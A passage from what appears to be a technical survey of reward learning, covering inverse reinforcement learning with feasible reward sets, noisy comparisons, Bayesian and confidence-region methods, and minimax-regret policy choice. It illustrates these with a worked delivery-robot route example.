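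This result allows any reward between −1 and 1 at each step. Metelli and colleagues found that under stricter assumptions about the reward, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can change the set a lot. Suppose the designer assumes that reward depends only on the state. The expert chooses an action that leads to the garden 51 per cent of the time and to the cellar otherwise, over one that leads to each half the time. She must like the garden at least as much as the cellar. But if the designer estimates the 51 per cent as 49 per cent, the designer will conclude that she likes the cellar at least as much as the garden. The same problem can arise if the designer assumes that the reward does not depend on the step number, or that the expert's actions are better than the rest by a fixed margin.

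*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) gives algorithms that work from existing recordings or ordinary interaction with the environment, which removes the need to sample any state at will. The number of samples they need and their running time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper also proves that the learned rewards transfer to a second environment if it is similar enough to the first.

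Even requirements that grow only polynomially with the number of states are no use for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. Linear features solve this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that they don't solve it for computing the set of utility functions that fit. In the worst case, an algorithm must still observe the expert in every state.

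The proof uses a robot that starts at a random junction, makes one turn and stops. The reward has one feature, which is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. If the expert turns left at every junction, any weight from 0 to 1 fits. If she turns right at even one junction, both turns must be equally good, so only a weight of 0 fits. A designer who has seen her turn left at 999 of the 1,000 junctions still can't tell which set of weights is correct.

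The trouble comes from asking whether a reward makes the expert exactly optimal. With a weight of 1, one wrong turn among 1,000 junctions costs the expert only 0.001 on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership of the set with a graded measure, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under a given reward. For the owner's drive along B, this is 0 at c = 0.3, 0.04 at c = 0.24 and 1 at c = 0. Their algorithm takes a reward that the designer proposes and reports whether the shortfall is below a threshold. With d linear features, the number of environment samples it needs is of the order of

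(H⁵d / ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors, and S no longer appears. The price is that the designer gets a verdict on one reward at a time and no description of the whole set.

To narrow down the shaping terms, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collects demonstrations from several environments. It first cycles through every available one to get a reliable estimate, then chooses those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Its guarantee covers transfer to any transition probabilities, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

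### Using only imperfect demonstrators

All of these sets become wrong if the designer treats a poor demonstration as optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, Kim and colleagues replace the equation for an optimal expert with an inequality for each demonstrator k:

E[v(s₀)] − expected return of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ.

Here εₖ is the most by which demonstrator k could fall short of the best policy, and the designer must supply it. The inequalities for v stay the same, and the feasible set is the intersection of the sets for all the demonstrators.

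Two bad drivers can reveal more about c than one good one. Say one employee always drives route A, and the designer knows that this loses at most 0.7 compared with the best route. Another always drives C and loses at most 0.3. At c = 0.4 the true losses are 0.6 and 0.2, so both bounds are correct. The first gives

(2 − 2c) − (3 − 6c) ≤ 0.7, so c ≤ 0.425,

and the second gives

(2 − 2c) − 1 ≤ 0.3, so c ≥ 0.35.

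The remaining comparisons do not narrow the interval for c any further. It runs from 0.35 to 0.425, less than a third of the width of the interval derived from the owner's perfect drive along B, although neither employee ever took B. A value of c above 0.425 would make the driver of A look worse than her bound allows, and a value below 0.35 would do the same for the driver of C.

Kim and colleagues proved two results about how close the set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. In the first, the remaining error is small if some blend of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their bounds are small. The second works as in the example and needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but every seriously wrong reward must put at least one demonstrator over her bound. They also show that a new demonstrator will always shrink the set if her bound is small enough relative to the share of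 her time she spends on steps nobody else has taken.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one version, each added demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the true best policy falls short of optimal under the recovered reward, where 0 is perfect. The rival method, maximum entropy, assumes that demonstrators choose according to a softmax rule.

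| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, 1 demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing knowledge, 20 demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each, 1 demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One shortcut each, 20 demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most informative test, because none of the demonstrators in that version drove well. Maximum entropy hardly improved, because it kept rewarding passing the shortcuts without taking them, as most demonstrators did.

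An approximate version trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score chains of arithmetic tool calls. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools and made dummy calls for the others. The learned score ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

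The weakness of this method is that the bounds are hard to set. They reveal so much because they are in units of utility, but a designer who doesn't know the utility function will rarely know how much utility a demonstrator loses. If the designer sets the bound for the driver of A at 0.5 instead of 0.7, the set becomes 0.35 to 0.375, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while checking how well the resulting policy performs, but this requires some other way to judge performance.

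### What one mistake does

A wrong answer to a comparison also removes the true value from the set. If the owner compares A with C after her first two answers and picks A by mistake, the set shrinks to the interval from 0.25 to 1/3. Nothing in the calculation shows that this interval excludes the true value.

Other mistakes leave the set empty. Suppose she prefers B to C and C to A, but picks A over B. The three differences are p − 2m, 6m − 2p and p − 4m. They add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and the largest margin t is zero. The same happens with any cycle of preferences, whatever the features. This outcome is better for the designer, who at least learns that something is wrong.

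Shi and Knox present one feature of their method as an advantage: it never runs into a contradiction. It asks only questions that divide the current set of utility functions, so some functions remain whichever answer the person gives. But this also means that a contradiction can never reveal a wrong answer. If a person gets one answer in 20 wrong, the chance that 50 answers contain no mistake is about 8 per cent. A designer who uses real answers therefore needs a way of computing the set that tolerates some wrong answers.

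### Slack variables

The simplest repair is to loosen the inequalities. Kim and colleagues allow each answer to be wrong by up to ε:

w · (ψ(rejected) − ψ(preferred)) ≤ ε.

For the owner's cycle, with p fixed at 1, the set depends on ε as follows.

| ε | Values of c that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.3 only |
| 0.4 | 0.267 to 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.233 to 0.4 |

The smallest slack ε that makes the set non-empty leaves only the value 0.3, which is wrong. The set includes the true value again when ε reaches 0.6, because A is 0.6 worse than B for her. In general, the set is certain to include the true function only if ε is at least as large as her worst mistake, and that much slack also weakens the constraints from her correct answers. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty. In this example, that procedure would reduce ε below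 0.6 without any sign that the set had lost the true value.

The designer can also give each answer its own slack and minimise the total. This gives c = 1/3 and puts all the slack on "A over B", the answer that was wrong. However, this method returns only a single value of c, and with several mistakes it may put slack on answers that were correct.

Slack requires no assumption about the shape of people's errors. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee about predictions instead. With N answers, and with probability at least 1 − δ, a utility function that satisfies all the loosened inequalities will violate the one from a new answer with probability at most

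√(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For δ = 0.05, this is 12 per cent after 100 answers and 4 per cent after 1,000. The formula holds for a utility function fixed in advance, but not for one fitted to the answers, because it doesn't account for the number of features. With 1,000 features and 100 answers, a designer can usually find weights that fit any answers, even ones decided by coin tosses, and those weights will predict the next toss no better than chance. The number of answers needed to fit a function reliably therefore grows with the number of features. Computing time is less of a problem, since it grows only polynomially with the number of features.

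### A posterior by random sampling

Slack treats every function in the set as equally plausible. A Bayesian posterior gives each function a probability, and a wrong answer lowers that probability without ruling anything out. With the Bradley–Terry model,

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · (ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)))),

where P(w) is the prior and the product has one factor for each answer.

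In the robot example, suppose c has a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and p stays at 1. The probability that c is between 0.25 and 0.5 is 25 per cent before she answers. After the answers "B over A" and "B over C", it rises to 79 per cent if β is 10, but only to 28 per cent if β is 1, which assumes she makes frequent mistakes.

The posterior is also usable when the owner's answers form a cycle. With β = 10, it correctly favours B as her best route, with a probability of 96 per cent. It gives only a 3 per cent probability to c being 0.4 or more. Under the model, an owner with c = 0.4 would pick A over B only about once in 400 times, so her choice of A makes lower values of c more probable. A posterior is as sensitive to the choice of β as a slackened set is to the choice of ε.

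A designer can calculate the posterior on a grid when there is one unknown, but this is impossible with dozens, so the usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts from some weights, proposes a small random change, and compares the posterior probability before and after. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. After many proposals, the weights it has visited form a sample from the posterior.

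With demonstrations, this is very slow, because checking each proposal means working out the best policy for it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, point out that comparisons avoid this step. The formula needs only the feature totals of the judged trajectories, which never change. Their method, Bayesian REX, works in three stages:

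1. It trains a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 features. The training tasks include predicting the next screen, the action between two screens and the time between them, as well as fitting the ranked demonstrations.
2. It freezes the network and adds up the features along each demonstration.
3. It samples the 64 weights that turn the features into a reward.

With m demonstrations, k features and N proposals, the last stage takes about mkN multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples for 12 ranked demonstrations of an Atari game (66 comparisons) took about five minutes on a laptop. The older method would have taken over ten hours on a graphics processor to draw a single sample.

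Brown and colleagues then trained agents on the average reward in the sample. These agents beat the best demonstration in all five games tested, and in three games they beat T-REX, which fits one reward to the same rankings. The sample also shows how uncertain a policy's value is. One run of the policy gives its average feature totals, and multiplying these by each sampled set of weights gives a list of possible returns. The table shows the list's mean and 5th percentile, the return that the policy exceeds under 95 per cent of the sampled rewards.

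| Policy | Mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops, and most of the sampled rewards give a small positive amount for each moment of survival. A single fitted reward would probably have ranked this agent first, but its 5th-percentile return across the samples is low. In Breakout, however, the best player has the lowest 5th percentile. The demonstrations scored at most 32, so they provided little information about how to value a game that reached 401. A low percentile indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be good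 or bad. When Brown and colleagues added one game by the best player and one by an idle agent to the ranking, the best player's percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle agent's fell to −13.5.

A posterior gives correct probabilities only if the prior and the choice model are right and the sampler has run long enough. The time per proposal grows in proportion to the number of features, and the number of proposals needed usually grows too, so sampling all the weights of a large network is impractical. Bayesian REX freezes the network, which also means treating the 64 features as certain. If the owner dislikes noise and no feature measures it, more sampling will not reveal that dislike.

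### A confidence ellipsoid

With many answers, the designer can skip the sampling and draw a region around the best fit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a linear utility and the Bradley–Terry model. Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood weights from n comparisons, w\* the true weights and d the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

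√((ŵ − w\*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (ŵ − w\*)) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all the comparisons, where x is the difference in feature totals between the two options. B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the region bounded if some combination of features never varied. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The number γ is

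γ = 1 / (2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)),

where L is a limit on the length of the feature vectors.

All the weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around ŵ. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested well and long in the others. If half the questions are about A and B and half are about B and C, then, with the weights in the order p, m,

Σ = [[1, −3], [−3, 10]].

With λ near zero, the ellipse is about 11 times as long as it is wide. Along its long axis, m rises by 0.30 for every 1 that p rises. Moving in that direction changes both weights but has little effect on their ratio. The answers to these questions therefore give a poor estimate of the overall scale of the owner's utility but a much better estimate of c, which determines her best route.

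The width of the ellipsoid shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many comparisons for the same precision, and halving the width requires four times as many. The width grows much faster with the scale of the utilities. The factor 1/γ² is about 26 when LB is 1 and about 22,600 when LB is 5. If options differ greatly in utility, people nearly always choose the same one, so it is hard to estimate the size of the difference from how often they choose it. Zhu and colleagues use the ellipsoid to choose policies cautiously, picking the one whose worst value within it is highest.

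Because C is unknown, the formula shows how the region's size changes but not what the size is. It also assumes that the choice model is right. If the owner presses the wrong button one time in five, regardless of the routes, the maximum-likelihood estimate of c tends to 1/3. More answers shrink the ellipsoid around that value until it excludes 0.4, and a posterior based on the same model has the same problem. A set with a slack of 0.6 still contains 0.4 after any number of these answers, but once the owner has answered both questions both ways, it never gets narrower than 0.2 to 0.4.

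## Choosing a policy when the utility function is known only up to a set

When the robot's owner has said only that she prefers route B to route A, c could be anything from 0.25 to 1. Route B is best if c is below 0.5, and route C is best if it is above. The robot may have to set out before she answers another question, so the designer needs a rule for choosing a policy while a set of utility functions is still possible.

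### Four rules

The simplest rule is to pick any utility function in the set and treat it as the true one. A designer who picks c = 0.3 will send the robot along B, and one who picks 0.9 will send it along C. If c is really 1, B is worth 0 to the owner and C is worth 1, but the designer who picked 0.3 could not tell this from the calculation.

A designer with a posterior can choose the policy with the highest average utility. If every c from 0.25 to 1 is equally likely, the average c is 0.625. Each route's utility is linear in c, so B has an average utility of 0.75 and C has 1, so the robot takes C. With a prior that favours low values, the average c could fall below 0.5, and the robot would take B.

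Maximin needs no prior. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case utility over the set. Route B has utility 0 at c = 1, while route C has utility 1 for every c, so maximin chooses C.

Minimax regret also uses the worst case, but it measures a policy's loss relative to the best policy available. Suppose the robot takes B with probability q and C otherwise. If c is 0.25, always taking B is best, and the robot's average loss is 0.5(1 − q). If c is 1, always taking C is best, and the average loss is q. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 1/3.

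| Policy | Utility at c = 0.25 | Utility at c = 1 | Average utility, uniform c | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −3 | −0.75 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B with probability 1/3, C with 2/3 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The worst-case regret of 1/3 is an average over many trips. If c is 1, the owner loses the value of one parcel on one trip in three and nothing on the others. If the robot has to use the same route on every trip, C has the smallest worst-case regret.

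### Lowest utility or largest regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for minimax regret over maximin. Maximin judges a policy by its value under the utility function in the set where it does worst, even if no other policy would do better under that function. A policy has regret under a utility function only if another policy does better under the same function. If the minimax regret is δ, the designer also knows that no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever function in the set is true.

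The owner's second answer, "B over C", shows how maximin and minimax regret differ. It leaves c between 0.25 and 0.5. B and C now have the same worst-case value, 1, so they tie under maximin. But B is at least as good as C for every remaining c. Its regret is zero throughout the set, so minimax regret selects B even though the designer still doesn't know c.

Maximin's choice also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of utility. If the designer has only the first answer and measures every route's utility relative to B's, B scores 0 for every c, while C scores 2c − 1, which can be as low as −0.5, so maximin picks B. If the designer measures utility relative to C's instead, maximin picks C. Comparisons between routes don't fix a zero point, so the owner's answer can't determine which one to use. The choice of zero point doesn't affect regret, because regret is a difference between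 two utilities and the zero point cancels.

Regret has a similar weakness, because it depends on the unit of loss. The calculation above used parcels. If the designer uses rough metres instead, losing half a parcel at c = 0.25 counts as two metres, and losing one parcel at c = 1 counts as one metre. Equalising the worst cases now requires 2(1 − q) = q, so the robot should take B with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Parcels are a sensible unit only if a parcel matters about equally to the owner whatever c is. The unit no longer matters once a policy has zero regret, as B does after the second answer.

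### Constraint generation

The designer can compare three routes by hand, but a robot that makes many decisions has far too many policies for that, so Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the total discounted probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a. If r is the list of step rewards, the policy's expected return is r · f. The designer can recover the policy by dividing each f(s, a) by the sum of the frequencies for state s.

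For a feasible set R, the definition of minimax regret then has three stages:

regret(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f)

worst regret(f) = max over r in R of regret(f, r)

minimax regret = min over f of worst regret(f)

One can think of choosing a policy as a game. The designer picks f, and an imaginary adversary replies with a reward r from the set and the policy g that is best for r.

Designers can solve some maximin problems one step at a time, working backwards from the end. For regret, this would let the adversary use one reward function at the first step and a different one at the second, which makes the adversary too strong. Regan and Boutilier therefore optimise over the whole behaviour at once. The difficulty is that there is one constraint for every possible reply, and infinitely many replies. Their algorithm, a form of Benders' decomposition, adds only the constraints it needs:

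1. The master program is a linear program. It finds the policy f with the smallest worst regret against a short list of replies.
2. A subproblem finds the adversary's best reply to f among all rewards in the set and all policies.
3. If this reply causes no more regret than the master program predicted, f is the minimax-regret policy, and the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise the algorithm adds the reply to the list and returns to the master program.

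After the owner's first answer, it takes three rounds if the robot starts from route A:

| Round | Robot's policy | Predicted worst regret | Adversary's reply | Actual worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | c = 1, drive C | 4 |
| 2 | C | 0 | c = 0.25, drive B | 0.5 |
| 3 | B with probability 1/3, C with 2/3 | 1/3 | Neither old nor new replies do better | 1/3 |

The master program is fast to solve, but the subproblem is slow because the adversary chooses r and g together, and multiplying two unknowns makes the problem non-convex. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables, one for each action in each state, equal 1 if the adversary takes that action and 0 otherwise. In their tests on random decision processes with five actions per state, computing time rose so steeply with the number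 of states that exact solutions were practical only for small problems.

They therefore also tried a linear relaxation, which lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting values no longer describe a real policy, but the reward function is still in the set, so the algorithm keeps it and computes the best policy for it in the ordinary way. This gives the adversary a feasible reply, though perhaps not the most damaging one. On average, the error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent.

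Because the relaxation can miss the worst reply, it can underestimate the regret but never overestimate it. A designer therefore can't rely on the relaxed figure alone to promise the owner that she will never lose more than δ.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion to a finite list of decision processes. These can differ in transition probabilities and starting states as well as rewards, so the criterion can also cover uncertainty about, for example, how slippery the ground is under a robot.

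### Nondominated policies

The adversary needs only policies that are best for at least one reward in the set. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls these policies nondominated. Before the owner answers anything, all three routes are nondominated. After her first answer, A is best only at c = 0.25, where it ties with B, so the designer can ignore A.

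With a list of nondominated policies, the algorithm no longer needs the mixed-integer program. For each policy g on the list, a small linear program finds the reward that gives g the greatest advantage over the robot's current policy. The adversary's best reply is the policy and reward with the largest advantage. On tiny problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth of the time. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm, including this one, solves every case in reasonable time.

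The 2010 algorithm builds the list by starting with one policy and changing its action in a single state. A linear program then searches the feasible set for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If such a reward exists, the algorithm computes the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The list is complete when the linear program finds no such reward for any single-state change to any policy on it.

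The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many unknown parameters the reward function has. In random problems with 64 states, there were on average 2 nondominated policies with two unknowns, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The time to find them rose from about one second to more than 21 hours.

A partial list of policies is often enough. If leaving some policies out lowers the best attainable return by at most ε for every reward in the set, the robot's worst-case regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. With 256 states and six unknowns, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. The algorithm found them in under two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds. The designer can find the policies before the owner answers the first question.

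With the 2010 method, the designer didn't know how large ε was. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solved this with an algorithm that finds the list's largest error by checking only the corners of the regions where each listed policy is best. Suppose the designer has listed only A and C, and c can be anything from 0 to 1. A is better below c = 1/3 and C is better above it, so the corners are 0, 1/3 and 1. At 1/3, A and C are each worth 1 but B is worth 4/3, so the list's largest error is 1/3 and the algorithm adds B. The list has no error at the new corners, 0.25 and 0.5, so it is complete.

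Each new answer shrinks the feasible set, and some policies on the list become dominated. The 2011 method replaces them with ones that matter more. Regan and Boutilier tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The list held less than 5 per cent of all nondominated policies, so that each calculation took no more than a second. The bound on regret stalled at about 18 per cent of its starting value with a fixed list, but fell to zero when the algorithm updated the list between answers.

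### Pessimism over a confidence ellipsoid

When answers are noisy, Zhu and colleagues apply maximin to their confidence ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ. Because the region has such a simple shape, there is a formula for the lowest utility of a policy π anywhere in it:

ŵ · (μ(π) − v) − b × √((μ(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(π) − v)).

Here μ(π) is the policy's average feature totals, b is the bound on the estimation error that defines the ellipsoid, and v is a reference point the designer chooses. The first term is the fitted utility, and the second is a penalty that is large when the policy relies on combinations of features that the comparisons rarely tested. Maximin depends on the zero point of utility, which v sets. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data as v.

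The chosen policy provably falls short of the best one by at most a constant times b, multiplied by the same square root evaluated for the best policy. The comparisons therefore need to cover the features of the best policy well, but they don't need to cover those of every bad policy.

A policy that simply maximises the fitted utility has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues show this with four actions and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

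| Action | Features | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Only one question, which compares actions 2 and 3, gives evidence about the first feature. All the others compare actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person wrongly chooses action 2 over action 3 with probability 0.27. If she does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the plain policy usually takes action 1 or 2 instead of action 4, losing at least 1. The plain policy's expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 no matter how many times the designer asks the person to compare actions 1 and 2.

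The pessimistic policy avoids this because actions 1 and 2 both depend on the first feature, and the penalty for relying on it never disappears. Action 4 depends only on the second feature, about which there is plenty of evidence. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

The example is artificial, since a designer who could ask more questions would repeat the decisive one. But a designer with a fixed set of answers can't, and a large reward model has many features that few comparisons test. The formula is impractical for neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues point out that developers of language models get a similar effect by penalising a policy for moving away from the model they started with, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that people have judged.

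Later work suggests that this penalty can replace explicit pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies policies trained with a penalty on their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, a measure of how much the two policies differ. Any policy that could be best under such a penalty gives each answer a probability within a bounded multiple of the reference policy's. Because of this bound, a designer can act on the plain estimate and match the guarantees that earlier work obtained through optimism or pessimism. This doesn't contradict the four-action example, where the robot is free to always take action 1. The result bounds the loss in utility after subtracting the penalty, so the policy may not be close to the best one without the penalty.

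Pessimism of this kind deals with estimation error, but the feasible set can stay wide even with unlimited answers.

### A loss for each purpose

Lazzati and Metelli describe each purpose a designer may have for the utility function by a set of possible outputs and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad output x is if r is the true reward. For planning a route, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. For predicting how strongly the owner prefers one policy to another, x is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference. The robust choice is the x with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. For planning, this is the minimax-regret policy.

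Lazzati and Metelli call that worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. For planning a route, it is 1/3 after the owner's first answer and zero after her second. If the loss is too large for the purpose, the feedback is not good enough, and the designer has to collect more or accept a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli criticise most existing methods for acting on an arbitrary member of the set without estimating this loss.

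Their measure is also less strict than the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, who ask whether every remaining reward leads to the same output. Suppose two rewards remain. Under the first, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns nothing. Under the second, action 1 earns 0.9 and action 2 earns 1. The best action differs between the two rewards, but a robot that always takes action 1 never loses more than 0.1 relative to the best action. The best mixture takes action 2 about 9 per cent of the time and reduces the maximum loss to about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli are mistaken in suggesting that taking each action half the time would improve on always taking action 1, because it would lose 0.5 under the first reward.

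### Rob-ReL

No single algorithm can find the robust choice for every purpose, so Lazzati and Metelli developed one, called Rob-ReL, for predicting the difference in expected return between two policies. It accepts comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations by experts whose distance from optimal has a known limit. Let m and M be the smallest and largest differences that any reward in the feasible set allows. A prediction x can be wrong by as much as M − x or x − m, and the larger of these is smallest at the midpoint:

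prediction = (M + m) / 2

worst-case error = (M − m) / 2.

Rob-ReL first estimates the policies from recordings by counting how often each policy takes each action in a given state. It also explores the demonstrators' environments to estimate their transition probabilities. Then it searches for m by repeatedly adjusting the reward to lower the predicted difference. Each piece of feedback has a multiplier that grows while the reward violates it, which pushes the reward back towards the feasible set. Rob-ReL finds M with a corresponding search.

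The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction's error is at most ε above the smallest worst-case error possible, and the worst-case error that Rob-ReL reports is within ε of the correct figure. For S states, A actions and H steps, the number of recordings needed for each policy is at most of the order of

(SAH⁵ / ε²ξ²) · log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors. Exploring a demonstrator's environment takes more, with S + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

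ξ is a margin by which some reward must satisfy every piece of feedback. For the owner's two answers, it can be as large as 1/3. If she called two routes equal and the designer entered this as two opposite inequalities, no reward could satisfy both with a positive margin, so the guarantee would not hold. The guarantee also fails if a wrong answer has excluded the true reward from the set.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on a simulated road with three lanes, where an agent passes balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person, Alice, values these items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to predict how much she prefers a policy of always steering right over one of always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL received six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons.

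The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02. The output was therefore the midpoint, 0.2, which had a worst-case error of 0.82 and an actual error of 0.19. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have led to an error of about 1.64, if the pick was at one end of the range and the truth was at the other.

The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback had not established which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL at least reports this uncertainty. The experiment used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it tested the search for m and M but not the estimation. For a road of this size, with ε = ξ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for the number of recordings needed gives more than three billion before its constant factor, so it is useful mainly for showing how the requirement grows.

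### Choosing a reward function to act on

Sometimes the designer wants to output a reward function, for instance because its use is still undecided. If the loss is the distance between two rewards, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the point whose greatest distance from any member is smallest. An arbitrary member of the set could be wrong by as much as the largest distance between two members. With Euclidean distance, the centre's worst-case error is between 50 and 71 per cent of that.

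The centre can lie outside the feasible set when the designer uses a different loss. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two possible rewards. The actions earn 1, 0 and 0.5 under one reward, and 0, 1 and 0.5 under the other. A robot that acts on either reward loses 1 if the other is true. A reward that ranks the third action highest matches neither possibility, but a robot that acts on it loses only 0.5 whichever is true. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier work had looked for rewards only inside the set.

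Choosing c carefully can remove the planning loss entirely. The value c = 0.25 still fits the owner's two answers, but it makes A and B equally good, so a robot that plans with it might take A, which loses 1 if c is really 0.5. A robot that plans with any c strictly between 0.25 and 0.5 takes B, which loses nothing.

### A new route

B's zero regret holds only for the three routes on the original map. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about transplant policies, where the available options change and the designers want to reuse what they have learned about each person's values. A small regret over one set of policies doesn't show that they have learned the person's weights, and the bound doesn't generally carry over to another set. They can get a bound that does carry over by computing regret over all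 possible weight vectors of length 1, as if each were an option. If w is the chosen vector and w\* the true one, the regret is

w\* · w\* − w\* · w = ½ |w − w\*|²,

so a regret of at most ε²/2 means that the weights are within ε of the truth.

Suppose the council opens route E, which delivers three parcels over five rough metres. Route E is worth 3 − 5c, so its advantage over B is 1 − 3c. Since c is between 0.25 and 0.5, the advantage is between −0.5 and 0.25. The midpoint rule gives an estimate of −0.125, with an error of at most 0.375. A designer who took an arbitrary c from the set could be wrong by as much as 0.75. At the owner's true c of 0.4, the advantage is −0.2.

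The designer can no longer guarantee that B is the best route, since E would be better by 0.25 if c were 0.25. The minimax-regret policy is now to take E with probability 1/3 and B otherwise, which gives a worst-case regret of 1/6. If the robot has to keep to one route, B is the better choice because its worst-case regret is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for E.

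## Choosing which question to ask next

The owner's first two answers left c between 0.25 and 0.5. To narrow this range as fast as possible, the designer can ask her to choose between two trips, one with 3 more parcels and 8 more rough metres than the other. The extra parcels are worth the extra rough ground if 3 − 8c is positive, which means c is below 0.375, so her answer halves the range. But it would not change the choice of route on the original map, because B is the best of the three routes for every remaining c.

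If route E opens, with three parcels and five rough metres, the designer needs to know only whether c is above or below 1/3, the value at which E and B are equally good. Suppose every c in the interval is equally likely and the owner makes no mistakes. The halving question then gives one bit of information about c, while a question about E and B gives 0.92 bits. But the question about E and B always settles which route to take, while the halving question does so only if c is above 0.375. Otherwise, the answer leaves c between 0.25 and 0.375, where either route could be best.

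The designer can get the same information without showing her route E. A and C are also equally good at c = 1/3, so she can compare those instead, although the robot should take neither. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) builds a method on comparisons of this kind. Its example is a program that buys flights for a customer. She adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the best flight, a non-stop one for 7 dollars, but this reveals nothing about how much she dislikes flying overnight. The method therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would buy an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice shows whether the reward function needs a penalty for overnight flights.

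In simulations with 10,000 possible reward functions, asking for the best of a small random selection led to better behaviour in new environments than asking for the best of all 10,000. The advantage appeared after as few as five questions. Choosing the selections by how much information they were expected to provide improved the results much further.

### Volume removal and information gain

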